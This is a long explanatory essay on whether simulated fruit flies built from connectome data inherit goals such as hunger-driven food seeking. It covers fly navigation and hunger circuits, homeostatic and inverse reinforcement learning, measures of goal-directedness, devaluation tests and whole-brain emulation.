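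A chemical messenger called neuropeptide F is one of the signals of hunger in the fly's brain. When Krashes and colleagues stimulated the neurons that produce it, fed flies used their memory of sugar as starved flies do. The messenger acts on dopamine neurons called MP1, which connect to one region of the mushroom body. Krashes and colleagues counted six of these cells, although the later review puts the number at two pairs. Blocking the MP1 neurons made fed flies use the memory. *Behavioral Modulation by Spontaneous Activity of Dopamine Neurons* describes how activating them during the test stopped hungry flies from using it.

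Perisse, Owald and colleagues (2016), in *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition*, found the next link, a pair of mushroom-body output neurons called MVP2. Together, these experiments suggest the following sequence:

1. When the fly is hungry, neuropeptide F quiets the MP1 dopamine neurons.
2. MP1 normally holds MVP2 back, so MVP2 now responds more strongly to the odour.
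3. MVP2 inhibits other output neurons that drive avoidance.
4. The fly approaches the odour.

When Perisse and colleagues imposed activity on MVP2 in fed flies, the flies acted on their memory of food although they didn't need any.

In this circuit, hunger determines whether the fly acts on a memory, and the memory determines which odour it approaches. In other insects, a need can also determine which goal the animal pursues. *Remembering Components of Food in Drosophila* describes experiments in which locusts and cockroaches learned that one colour or odour went with carbohydrate and another with protein. They chose the cue for whichever nutrient they were short of.

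The fly's memory system has a partial check against sweetness without energy. According to *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward*, the MP1 neurons have a slow rhythm of activity. Half an hour after training, this rhythm is faster if the sugar was nutritious than if it had no food value. The faster rhythm accompanies the formation of a long-term memory.

Hunger also affects how well flies remember danger. In *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila*, starved flies remembered an odour paired with electric shock better than fed flies did when tested immediately after training. The improvement disappeared when the researchers blocked any of three links in a pathway from hormone-releasing cells to the MP1 neurons. But Plaçais and Preat, in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, found that starved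 flies stop forming long-term memories of this kind, apparently to save energy. Activating two pairs of dopamine neurons during training restored the ability.

Some of these changes are physical but would not appear in a table of connections. *Synaptic enrichment and dynamic regulation of the two opposing dopamine receptors* reports that ten hours or more without food raised the amount of one dopamine receptor in the endings of reward-related neurons.

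### Neurons that encode where to go

A fly that is motivated to walk still needs a direction. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, held flies in place on a small ball floating on air. A screen around each fly showed one bright bar that moved as the fly turned, much as the sun would. Flies often used the bar to keep the same course for hundreds of body lengths, and different flies took different courses.

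Two groups of neurons track directions during such a walk. In each group, the active cells form a patch, or bump, whose position in the brain corresponds to an angle. The bump in the EPG cells acts as a compass, following the direction the fly is facing. The bump in the FC2 cells seems to encode the direction the fly is trying to go.

These directions are usually the same, so Mussells Pires and colleagues separated them by suddenly moving the bar 90 degrees, as if something had spun the fly round, and holding it there for two seconds. The compass bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was. The fly then turned back to its old course. The researchers analysed only trials in which this happened, because in the others the fly's goal might have changed too.

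They then changed the goal by using a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two positions, which should correspond to directions about 173 degrees apart. The flies took courses that differed by 166 degrees on average. Control flies, whose FC2 cells did not respond to the laser, did not switch courses in this way.

### From a direction to a turn

Knowing that the goal is north doesn't tell a fly whether to turn left or right, because that depends on which way it is facing. A set of 24 neurons called PFL3 makes the comparison. Mussells Pires and colleagues describe the firing of each one as

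f(cos(H − h) + d cos(G − g)),

where H is the fly's heading and G its goal. The cell responds most to heading h and goal g, the number d sets how strongly the goal counts, and f is a curve that converts the cell's voltage into a firing rate. Twelve of the cells promote left turns and twelve promote right turns, and the side with the higher total wins. The comparison depends on f being curved. If firing rose in a straight line with voltage, each side's total would be nearly the same whichever way the fly faced.

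*Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) explains the same comparison with arrows. The brain makes two copies of the heading arrow, one rotated 67.5 degrees left and the other 67.5 degrees right, and adds the goal arrow to each. The longer sum determines the turn.

If every arrow has length 1 and the fly is facing 30 degrees to the right of its goal, the left copy points 37.5 degrees to the left of the goal and the right copy points 97.5 degrees to the right. Adding the goal arrow to each copy gives lengths of about 1.89 and 1.32, so the fly turns left. When it faces the goal, both lengths are about 1.66 and it goes straight.

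The lengths are also equal when the fly faces directly away from its goal, so a simple version of this mechanism could get stuck there. Westeinde and colleagues found that a related group of cells, PFL2, is most active when the fly faces that way. When they activated PFL2, the flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and flies that had been walking forwards stepped backwards. These cells probably stop the fly from settling on the wrong course.

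Mussells Pires and colleagues also tested whether flies could remember a direction. They blew air at a fly from one direction for 30 seconds, stopped the air, and moved the bar by 180 degrees. Flies usually turned to face the direction the wind had come from. When the researchers disabled the EPG compass, flies still faced the wind while it was blowing but couldn't return to that direction afterwards. A fly facing upwind can therefore be responding directly to the wind or pursuing a remembered direction, and an observer who saw only the fly's position couldn't tell which.

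The researchers tested six wind directions and silenced about ten of the 24 PFL3 cells in some flies. Those flies held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer directions correctly than control flies, roughly as the model predicted.

The FC2 signal is probably the clearest internal goal found in an insect. It stays the same when the fly is pushed off course, moving it changes where the fly goes, and researchers have identified the neurons that turn the difference between the signal and the fly's heading into steering. But the signal specifies a compass direction, not food or safety. Experimenters usually make flies hungry and warm to get them to walk steadily, and FC2 activity doesn't show which of these conditions the fly is trying to change.

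It is also uncertain where the fly stores the goal. The FC2 bump sometimes drifted while the fly kept to its course, so the FC2 cells may only pass on a goal held elsewhere. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the memory could lie in synaptic strengths or in molecules inside the cells. A synapse count might not capture either.

The same neurons may help flies search for odours. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that FC2 activity signals the direction of an odour plume's edge before a fly returns to it. Minnick and colleagues' steering rule uses no comparable signal.

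### The goal circuit in software

Researchers had proposed from the wiring alone, including in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, that PFL3 cells steer towards a goal. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* cites six modelling studies in which PFL3 cells compare a goal with a heading. When Mussells Pires and colleagues took the preferred angles of all 24 cells from a connectome, their simulated circuit steered to the goal with a typical error of 0.06 degrees. This is good evidence that the comparison comes from the wiring.

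The researchers usually entered a direction as the goal, and the simulated circuit turned towards it. In one test, however, they used FC2 activity recorded from living flies as the goal, together with the position of the bar. The simulated turning signal matched the flies' actual turns well. The goal in that test did come from particular flies, but through a recording of their activity rather than a map of their connections.

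Neither Minnick and colleagues nor Muñoz Arias report a goal signal of this kind in their simulations of the whole nervous system. Minnick and colleagues' steering test bypassed the comparison, and there are several reasons to doubt that their network could make it.

Westeinde and colleagues explain that PFL3 cells receive about 80% of their heading information from inhibitory neurons. In the simulation, inhibition has no effect on PFL3 cells while they are silent. When Minnick and colleagues activated the region containing these inhibitory neurons, no other region responded.

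The left and right totals must also balance when the fly is on course. The map that Minnick and colleagues used has 8 PFL3 cells on one side and 17 on the other, which may reflect errors in tracing or labelling. Unless something corrected for this, the circuit would tend to steer to one side of its goal. The interface also passes on odours and looming shadows, but no distant landmark that could set the compass.

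### Hunger as a number

If a wiring map doesn't contain hunger, a programmer could add it. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of how to do this. It starts from the set point, the level of some internal quantity that the body needs, and defines drive as a measure of how far the actual level is from it. In Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, drive can combine many quantities, but with only one, a simple version is

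D = (set point − level)².

The reward for eating is the amount by which D falls. Suppose the set point is 10 and a piece of food raises the level by 2.

| Level before eating | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food is worth 20 to a very hungry animal and nothing to one that is nearly full. More generally, if the animal is short by x and the food supplies k, the reward is

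x² − (x − k)² = k(2x − k),

which is positive only if the shortage is more than half the size of the meal.

If drive is the straight-line distance from all the set points, one need can change how rewarding it is to meet another. An animal that is short of 6 units of food but has enough water has a drive of 6, and eating 2 units reduces it to 4, a reward of 2. If the animal is also short of 8 units of water, its drive is √(6² + 8²) = 10. The same meal then reduces its drive to about 8.94, a reward of only about 1.06, because thirst makes food less rewarding.

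Yoshida and colleagues derive the reward from the state of the body instead of letting the designer choose it. They also show mathematically that if future rewards count for somewhat less than present ones, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

This would be a better model of a fly's appetite than a fixed reward for reaching food, because the trained controller could use its energy level to ignore food when it was full. But a programmer would still choose the set point, the formula, and how much energy each meal supplies, whereas a fly's chemistry and ancestry determine what it needs. The experiments on MP1 and MVP2 also don't show that flies calculate anything like a squared difference.

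### What current simulations leave out

Eon Systems notes that living flies respond differently to the same stimulus depending on their hunger, their arousal, whether they have mated, and whether they are ready to lay eggs. Its simulated fly largely lacks internal states, hormones and learning.

The untrained networks have no metabolism either. Muñoz Arias comes closest to including one, because his program tracks the energy that the simulated muscles draw from a supply, which he compares to metabolism. But none of the simulated senses measures that supply, so the simulated fly would behave the same way however much energy it had used.

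Minnick and colleagues' network includes the cells that let hunger control a memory, namely dopamine neurons and MVP2, which it calls MBON11. But it leaves out neuropeptide F, the hunger-dependent signal that quiets the dopamine neurons. It also treats dopamine as a simple excitatory signal lasting a few milliseconds, so any synapse from the MP1 dopamine neurons onto MVP2 would excite it. This effect probably has the wrong sign, because in a living fly dopamine from MP1 makes MVP2 respond less to odours.

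### Teaching a simulated fly to avoid an odour

Minnick and colleagues' network has no hunger, but they did add learning. In a living fly, if dopamine arrives while an odour is activating some of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, those cells' connections to the output neurons weaken. When an odour comes with a shock, this weakening mainly reduces the fly's drive to approach the odour.

The simulated network has 15,523 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. The researchers let 8,377 of them change, choosing regions that receive dopamine signals about punishment. Each connection kept a trace of its Kenyon cell's recent spikes, which faded over about a fifth of a second. While a punishment signal was on, the connection weakened by

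η × trace × spikes of the output neuron,

where η sets the speed of learning. In living flies, the weakening doesn't require the output neuron to fire. Removing that factor from the rule left the main results unchanged.

Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour source. They then had six training episodes of six seconds each, with the punishment signal on throughout. Afterwards none reached the source, and the typical fly came no closer than about 20 millimetres. Firing in the output neurons that drive approach fell from 103 spikes per cycle to 37, while firing in those that drive avoidance stayed at about 50. The valence therefore dropped from 1.41 to −0.33, and the steering rule turned the body away from the odour.

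The flies had not learned to associate anything with the odour, though the result looks like learning that the odour is bad. When Minnick and colleagues gave other flies the punishment signal without the odour, the valence fell almost as far, to −0.29, and none of those flies reached the source either. The Kenyon cells in this network stay active without an odour, so the punishment signal alone weakened their connections.

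The result changed in the version that reduced the output of one class of smell-centre neurons to 15%, in which few Kenyon cells fire without an odour. Punishment together with the odour lowered the valence from 1.40 to −0.53, and again none of the 20 flies reached the source. Punishment alone left the valence at 1.38, and all 20 reached it. The result is more convincing because the researchers chose the 15% to make Kenyon-cell activity resemble a living fly's, not to make the learning work, and they set the rule for choosing it before trying different values.

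Even this version did not learn to avoid a specific smell while it was in the body, because the arena's odour activates every smell receptor. Minnick and colleagues tested separate odours outside the body. After training on one odour, the response to a second odour fell 13 to 28% as much as the response to the first if the two shared no receptor groups, and 70 to 96% as much if they shared three groups out of five. Living flies also generalise more between odours that activate similar sets of Kenyon cells.

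### Adding or subtracting

Minnick and colleagues also computed the valence by adding up the spikes of all the output neurons instead of subtracting avoidance from approach, and they varied which connections the punishment could weaken. The table shows the results for the network without the 15% adjustment.

| How the program calculates valence | Connections that could weaken | Valence after training | Trained flies that reached the source, of 20 |
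|---|---|---|---|
| Approach minus avoidance | Punishment regions | −0.33 | 0 |
| Approach minus avoidance | All | 0.03 | 2 |
| Sum of all output neurons | All | 0.24 | 19 |
| Sum of all output neurons | Punishment regions | 0.83 | 20 |

When the program calculated valence from the sum of spikes and all connections could weaken, training reduced the valence from 1.44 to 0.24, but 19 of the 20 flies still went to the odour. A sum of spikes can't be negative, so this version could never turn the fly away. The sum also couldn't fall to zero, because some output neurons receive much of their input from cells other than Kenyon cells and kept firing.

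There are good reasons to prefer subtraction. Aso and colleagues had shown that some output neurons make living flies approach and others make them leave, and a sum ignores that difference. But the map alone didn't make the program subtract. In a living fly, each output neuron's effect depends on the cells it connects to and what those cells do to the legs. In the simulation, the researchers decided how to combine the output neurons, and that decision determined whether the weakened connections visibly affected behaviour.

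### Whose preference changed

The researchers trained the simulated fly by switching on a punishment signal, which changed the balance of activity in a program. Nothing in the arena hurt the simulated fly, and its own dopamine neurons did not produce the signal. The training did not change the preference of the fly whose brain was mapped. She was dead, and nobody had tested whether she liked this odour.

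A preference can be just as much an animal's own when an experimenter imposes the signal that produces it. In 2009, Adam Claridge-Chang and colleagues created memories in living flies by using light to activate neurons that carry reinforcement, and it is natural to say that those flies' preferences changed. But a living fly also has dopamine neurons that respond to shocks and bitter tastes without an experimenter, and its own circuits turn the new balance into movement. In the simulation, the map supplied the connections that could weaken, but people decided when to weaken them, how to calculate the valence, and which way the body should turn.

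Minnick and colleagues suggest letting the network's own dopamine neurons supply the teaching signal. Researchers could then put something bitter at an odour source and see whether the simulated fly learned to stay away without anyone switching on a punishment. To find out whether hunger would make it approach anyway, they would also need to give it an energy level that its neurons could detect.

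## Inferring a goal from behaviour

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to search for a reward function that would make recorded behaviour the best choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, producing behaviour from a given reward function. If the inverse method worked reliably, researchers could apply it to a living fly and to its simulation, and check whether the two pursue the same things.

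Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring a goal from behaviour in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped solving it would help model how people and animals learn. They also pointed out that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a list of what the animal does in each situation.

### Fed and starved worms

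The roundworm *C. elegans* remembers the temperature at which it has been living. It later moves towards that temperature if it had food there, and away from it if it starved. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used the method to find out how the worms do this. They kept worms at 20°C, with or without food, then put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate without food that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. The plates ranged from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C.

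Their model treats movement as a compromise. A worm that makes no effort mostly keeps going as before, and steering towards something better has a cost. If p(s′|s) is the probability that a worm in state s would drift into state s′ without steering, the probability that it actually goes there is proportional to

p(s′|s) × exp(v(s′)).

Here v(s′) is the value of the new state: the reward the worm can expect from then on, minus the penalty for steering. If a worm would drift into either of two states equally often, and their values are 1 and 0, it will enter the first about 73% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the values from frequencies like these.

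Yamaguchi and colleagues described each state by the temperature the worm experienced and how fast it was changing. For fed worms, the state with the highest value was a steady 20 degrees. They favoured warming below that temperature and cooling above it. For starved worms, 20 degrees had a lower value than the temperatures around it, and they did not show the fed worms' preference for warming below 20 degrees and cooling above it.

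Several checks support the result for fed worms. The values predicted movements that the researchers had held back from the analysis, and the predictions were better when the values included the rate of temperature change as well as the temperature. Simulated worms that followed the values gathered near 20 degrees, whether they started at 15, 20 or 25. The pattern did not appear in 1,000 scrambled versions of the temperature records. Destroying the AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature, removed the worms' preference for warming or cooling, and they headed for the cold.

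The AFD experiment is the most persuasive check because it connects the inferred strategy to particular neurons. But the method could only reveal preferences about temperature, because the researchers had described the states in terms of temperature. The worms may have been looking for food where they last had it. The result also depends on the assumed drift, meaning how the model expects something to move without control. If someone applied the method to a marble in a bowl and assumed that an uncontrolled marble rolls in a straight line, they would conclude that the marble values the bottom. If they included gravity in the drift, the preference would disappear.

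Brain recordings can provide another check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice exploring an arena without explicit reward. The inferred rewards correlated with recorded dopamine, most strongly when the method inferred a spread of possible rewards for each action instead of a single number.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

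*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inverse problem ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a large family of them. Take any reward R for moving from state s to state s′, and replace it with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ can be any number that depends only on the state, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The best behaviour stays the same because the additions cancel from one step to the next. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, after discounting, subtracts it. If Φ is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the fly started and not on what it did.

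Suppose a fly is three steps from food and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. Let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be minus the number of steps remaining, so that R′ also rewards each step towards the food.

| What the fly does | Total reward for food alone | Total reward for food and progress |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the food | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| Waits for one step, then walks | 0.73 | 3.73 |

The second reward adds 3 in both cases, so walking straight there is better by the same amount under either reward. Nobody could tell from recordings of the fly's best walks which reward had trained it.

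The same problem affects hunger. Yoshida and colleagues, who define reward as a fall in drive, mention a link between their definition and this result. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the levels of drive at successive steps, the total reward over a long life is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

An animal that is rewarded whenever its hunger falls will behave just like one that is penalised for every moment it is hungry, so an observer can't tell from an animal's behaviour whether it is pursuing relief or avoiding need.

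So far, this assumes that the animal does whatever is best for it. Real animals make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what the animal wants and how well it pursues it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. For example, there are at least four ways to explain a fly that always walks to sugar:

- It wants sugar and is good at getting it.
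- It wants to avoid sugar and always chooses the worst possible action.
- It wants to make exactly the movements that it makes.
- It wants nothing and has a reflex for walking to sugar.

All four explanations fit everything the fly has done and, with suitable details, everything it will ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the strange explanations can be as simple as the sensible one. We rule out strange explanations of other people's behaviour by assuming a good deal about what people like and what mistakes they make. Such assumptions are harder to justify for a simulated fly, and it is a serious possibility that the fly wants nothing.

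### Moving the odour away from the food

New situations can still rule out many explanations of a simulated fly's behaviour if we make some assumptions about how it acts on its goals. Suppose the fly trained in an arena where sugar at point A gave off an odour, and its training included recorded tracks of living flies walking to A. It now reliably walks to A. It might be trying to reach food, climb the odour gradient, or copy the tracks. The table shows what each goal would lead it to do after the researchers rearrange the arena, assuming it can detect sugar only by taste.

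| Arrangement | Reach food | Climb the odour gradient | Copy recorded tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar and odour at A, as in training | Goes to A and eats | Goes to A | Goes to A |
| Sugar at A, odour at B | Goes to B, then searches elsewhere | Goes to B and stays | Goes to A |
| Sugar and odour at B | Goes to B and eats | Goes to B | Goes to A |

When only the odour moves, a fly seeking food still goes to B first, because the smell is its best clue. It behaves differently from the gradient climber only after it finds nothing to eat there, so researchers who end the run on arrival will miss the difference. The fly that copies tracks walks straight to the sugar and might seem the best of the three at finding food, but it would miss the sugar if that moved too.

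In Minnick and colleagues' arenas, food is only a source of odour, so no rearrangement could distinguish between the first two goals. More varied arenas would help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough in where actions lead, the inferred reward will carry over to a new environment even if it has not been fully identified.

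### Twenty candidate goals

Researchers can also train a simulated animal on each of several possible goals and see which goal produces behaviour most like the living animal's. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, did this with a simulated fly and 20 reward functions for exploration. Some rewarded surprise, others variety or control over what the fly senses. The fly chose among seven ready-made actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left and grooming, and its network did not use a connectome.

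After training, the researchers held each simulated fly in place on a ball, without light or odour. They compared it with nine living flies that Bella Brezovec and colleagues had recorded in the same conditions. In the living flies, activity in one brain region predicted with 66.5% accuracy whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. The flies' earlier movements predicted the direction with 60.5% accuracy.

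Nine of the 20 rewards produced simulated flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. Others matched the living flies' average balance of left and right turns but not the differences between individuals. Untrained networks did the same. The best overall match was DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which trains one network to explore in several styles and rewards it more when the style is easy to identify from what the fly senses. Its internal activity predicted turns with 82.1% accuracy, and its movements predicted them with 74.7%. Both figures are higher than the living flies', but their ratio is about the same.

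Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured flies that explore in different ways because together they cover more ground. If so, variety could benefit the population without being any fly's goal, since a fly that prefers left turns need not know or care what other flies do. DIAYN also kept each style fixed throughout a 30-minute test, which makes lasting individual habits more likely. Two comparison networks on the same schedule varied much less, so the reward seems to matter. But the experiment can rank only the 20 rewards the researchers included.

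### Measuring goal-directedness

We might ask whether a system has a goal at all before asking which goal it has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is. If the mouse goes towards it with probability q, its score for the goal of getting cheese is

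q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + ln 2.

The first two terms measure how well the goal predicts the mouse's choice, after allowing for the mouse's skill. Adding ln 2 compares this with a random guess. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its choice just as well.

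Four simulated flies in the same corridor, with food in place of cheese, would get these scores:

| Fly | Goal: reach the food | Goal: end up on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a script that says "go to the food" | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the food 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Replays an animation of walking left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |

The measure can distinguish a fly that responds to where the food is from one that replays an animation, but it is based only on behaviour, so it can't tell whether a brain or a script produces the response. For the same reason, Minnick and colleagues' fly without a mushroom body would score about as well as their intact fly once someone had set its valence by hand.

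The scores also depend on which goals the researchers consider. The animated fly seems to have no goal until someone adds "end up on the left" to the list. If researchers don't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues' method can search a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. Adding goals to the set can raise the system's score but never lower it. With a rich enough set, any fly that behaves predictably could get the maximum score.

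Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a goal with a rival explanation. A "device" follows a table that gives an action for each situation, while an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal. They start by treating the two as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to calculate

P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed actions if the system is some kind of agent, and D is their probability if it is some kind of device. Shorter descriptions can get more weight from the start. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when cold" is about as short as "keep the room at 20 degrees". A network that plays Go may only react to the board, but "it tries to win" is far shorter than a list of its connection strengths, so it counts as an agent. A three-rule script for a fly would be borderline too, like the thermostat.

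Orseau and colleagues give a system that moves along walls as an example of a device. The only goals they considered in their simulated world were reaching a red, green, blue or magenta balloon. If they had included "stay close to a wall" as a goal, the system might have counted as an agent.

### Goals suggested by a language model

A language model can propose goals for a whole brain. Yin and Cardona (2026) used one in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs* to describe what each of the fly brain's roughly 9,000 cell types does. Their software searched the literature and found known functions for 411 types. For each type, it then gave the model a list of its connections and the known functions of related neurons, but left out anything known about the type itself. The model also described six larger circuits.

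Many of the model's descriptions mention goals. For a circuit that runs from the mushroom body to a navigation centre, it wrote that the neurons weigh odours against hunger, guide the fly to food and suppress "maladaptive steering". The main summaries for five of the six circuits refer to hunger. A connectome doesn't record hunger or which turns are bad for a fly, so much of this language probably comes from experiments described in the text the model drew on, many of which used hungry flies.

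Yin and Cardona's own tests support this explanation. They used software to measure how similar the model's descriptions of 488 cell types were to published ones. Replacing the cell types' names with dummy names made only a small difference, so the model wasn't just remembering what it had read about them. In another test, they left out the known functions and disguised every name except the name of the type being described, and 77% of the descriptions became less like the published ones. One cell type, CB0499, helps to extend the proboscis, but the model, given only its connections, described it as a gate that favours signals from the left.

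The method can still make useful predictions. The model predicted from the wiring and the known functions of other neurons that a visual neuron called LoVPN responds less when other senses are active. An experiment published after the analysis found that the neuron responds more strongly to light in flies that have lost their antennae. This result supports a claim about how signals interact, but not one about what the fly is trying to achieve. Yin and Cardona also warn that two descriptions may score as very similar because they mention the same situation, even if they give conflicting accounts of what the neuron does.

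### Making the food worth less

Psychologists test for goals using outcome devaluation, which means reducing what an outcome is worth to an animal and seeing whether it changes its behaviour before it can learn a new response. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with a drug that made them sick. Back at the lever, which no longer produced food, they pressed less, even though pressing had never made them sick. They seem to have combined the knowledge that the lever brings this food with the knowledge that the food is now bad, whereas animals pressing out of habit would have continued.

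The companion test is contingency degradation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, citing Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson, describes how experimenters start giving the animal its reward whether or not it performs the action. If the animal then performs the action less often, it has been keeping track of whether the action affects whether it gets the reward.

*Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2024) reports a devaluation experiment on mealworms, the larvae of a beetle. The larvae learned which arm of a Y-shaped maze led to a slice of apple. Then, in a separate dish, ten of them tasted lemon after eating apple, while another ten tasted lemon after eating bran. When they returned to the maze, now without food, none of the first group chose the apple arm on the first trial, and all of the second group did. A pilot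 experiment suggested that the larvae hadn't simply lost interest in food. This is good evidence that the larvae chose the arm because of what they expected to find there, although the groups were small and the paper does not report a contingency test.

Crickets show how a response can become a habit. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets learned to associate an odour with water. After four pairings in one day, crickets showed no preference for the odour once they had drunk their fill. After four pairings a day for three days, they preferred it even when they weren't thirsty. Mizunami cites a similar effect of satiety in fruit flies. But the crickets got water whatever they did, so the experiments test whether the response to the odour depends on the value of water, not whether the insects know what their actions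 will lead to.

Bumblebees have passed a different kind of test, which required a new action to reach a familiar reward. According to *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), bees first learned to find a reward at a blue "flower" on the floor. When the flower was on the ceiling, they moved a ball under it, which let them reach the flower. Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) reports that about 80% of a new group succeeded even when barriers hid the flower from view. This result makes it less likely that the bees were only playing with the ball and reached the flower by luck.

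To test devaluation on a simulated fly, researchers could adapt the mealworm experiment:

1. Let the fly learn that one arm of a maze leads to sugar and the other to a different food.
2. Outside the maze, make the sugar bad for some flies and the other food bad for the rest.
3. Offer each fly both foods and check that it now refuses only the one that was made bad.
4. Return the flies to the empty maze, with learning switched off, and record which arm they choose.
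5. Repeat everything with shuffled networks.

The third step matters because weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits, as *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns. Using two foods also matters because, if hunger merely switched all food memories on or off, a full fly would ignore both arms whether or not it expected a particular food in each. For a contingency test, the researchers could deliver sugar equally often whichever arm the fly chose. Switching off learning in step 4, which is hard to do in a living animal, would guarantee that the fly learned nothing new during the test.

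Current simulations aren't ready for a devaluation test. Asis made a whole-brain model able to learn about specific odours. After training, the response of the neurons that drive approach fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second for a punished odour, but changed little for an unpunished one. However, the punishment was the forced firing of 12 dopamine neurons, so there was no food or other outcome for the fly to learn about or for an experimenter to devalue. With a different learning rule, the simulated fly unlearned and relearned its response four times, but each change required further training with the odour, which a devaluation test doesn't allow. Asis could not test learning from reward, because sugar did not activate the model's reward neurons.

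Even if a simulated fly passed both tests, it might not have inherited its goal from a real fly. A programmer could write a short script that records which food is in each arm and how often each arm yields food, stores a number for how good each food is, and picks the better arm. Lowering the number for sugar would make the fly choose the other arm. The script would have an internal goal, but the programmer would have supplied all of it.

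## What a faithful copy of an animal or a person would inherit

A script that stores sugar's value as a number could pass a devaluation test, but its goal would come entirely from the programmer. A faithful emulation would be at the other extreme, because its behaviour would have the same internal causes as the original's. Nobody has yet built one of any animal. If somebody did, it would inherit far more from the animal than today's fly simulations do, but it might still not want everything the animal wanted.

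### Any fly's goals and one fly's goals

Nearly every hungry fruit fly extends its proboscis to sugar, but only some have learned that a particular odour predicts sugar. The response to sugar depends on wiring that flies share, which is why it persisted when Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among cells of the same type. The learned preference for the odour depends on the strengths of certain synapses in the individual fly's mushroom body, and perhaps on changes inside its neurons.

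Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, say researchers can judge a copy by comparing its behaviour with that of the original individual or with that of typical brains. A copied fly could do well in the second comparison, by feeding, grooming and escaping like any other fly, without having any preference that its original had learned.

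To test whether an emulation inherits what its original learned, researchers could train one fly to expect sugar with odour A and another to expect it with odour B. They could then scan both brains, build both emulations the same way, and offer each emulation both odours. If each chose the odour its original had been trained on, the choice could not have come from the interface or the species, because both emulations would share these.

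Scanning errors are more likely to distort learned preferences than shared ones. Suppose a scan misses one synapse in five at random. A pathway of 1,000 synapses will appear to have about 800, give or take 13, and the modeller can compensate by giving each synapse a little more weight. A connection of 10 synapses will appear to have about 8, give or take 1.3. If learning had added or removed one synapse there, nobody could tell from the scan. But a memory that changed a thousand such connections in the same direction could still show up in their total.

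Linssen and Koene write that missing synapses in an emulated person could erase or distort memories, much as a head injury can. Checks on a map of a fly larva's brain suggest that tracing misses some synapses. Whether this matters depends on where the gaps fall and how robustly the network stores information.

### Why current models are composites

Eon's fly has one animal's brain wiring and another's body, partly for convenience, since both already existed. It is also hard to get both the wiring and the neural activity from a single animal. Researchers can measure how neurons behave only while the animal is alive, but mapping all its synapses requires slicing up its brain, so they have to record the activity first and then map the same brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call such datasets exceptionally rare.

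The recordings are also incomplete. The best cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain or about half of a roundworm's neurons. They last minutes or hours, and most sample too slowly to detect single spikes. Modellers fill the gaps with averages and guesses, such as the single synaptic weight that Shiu and colleagues used for a whole brain. The original 1986 map of the roundworm's nervous system also combined data from several worms.

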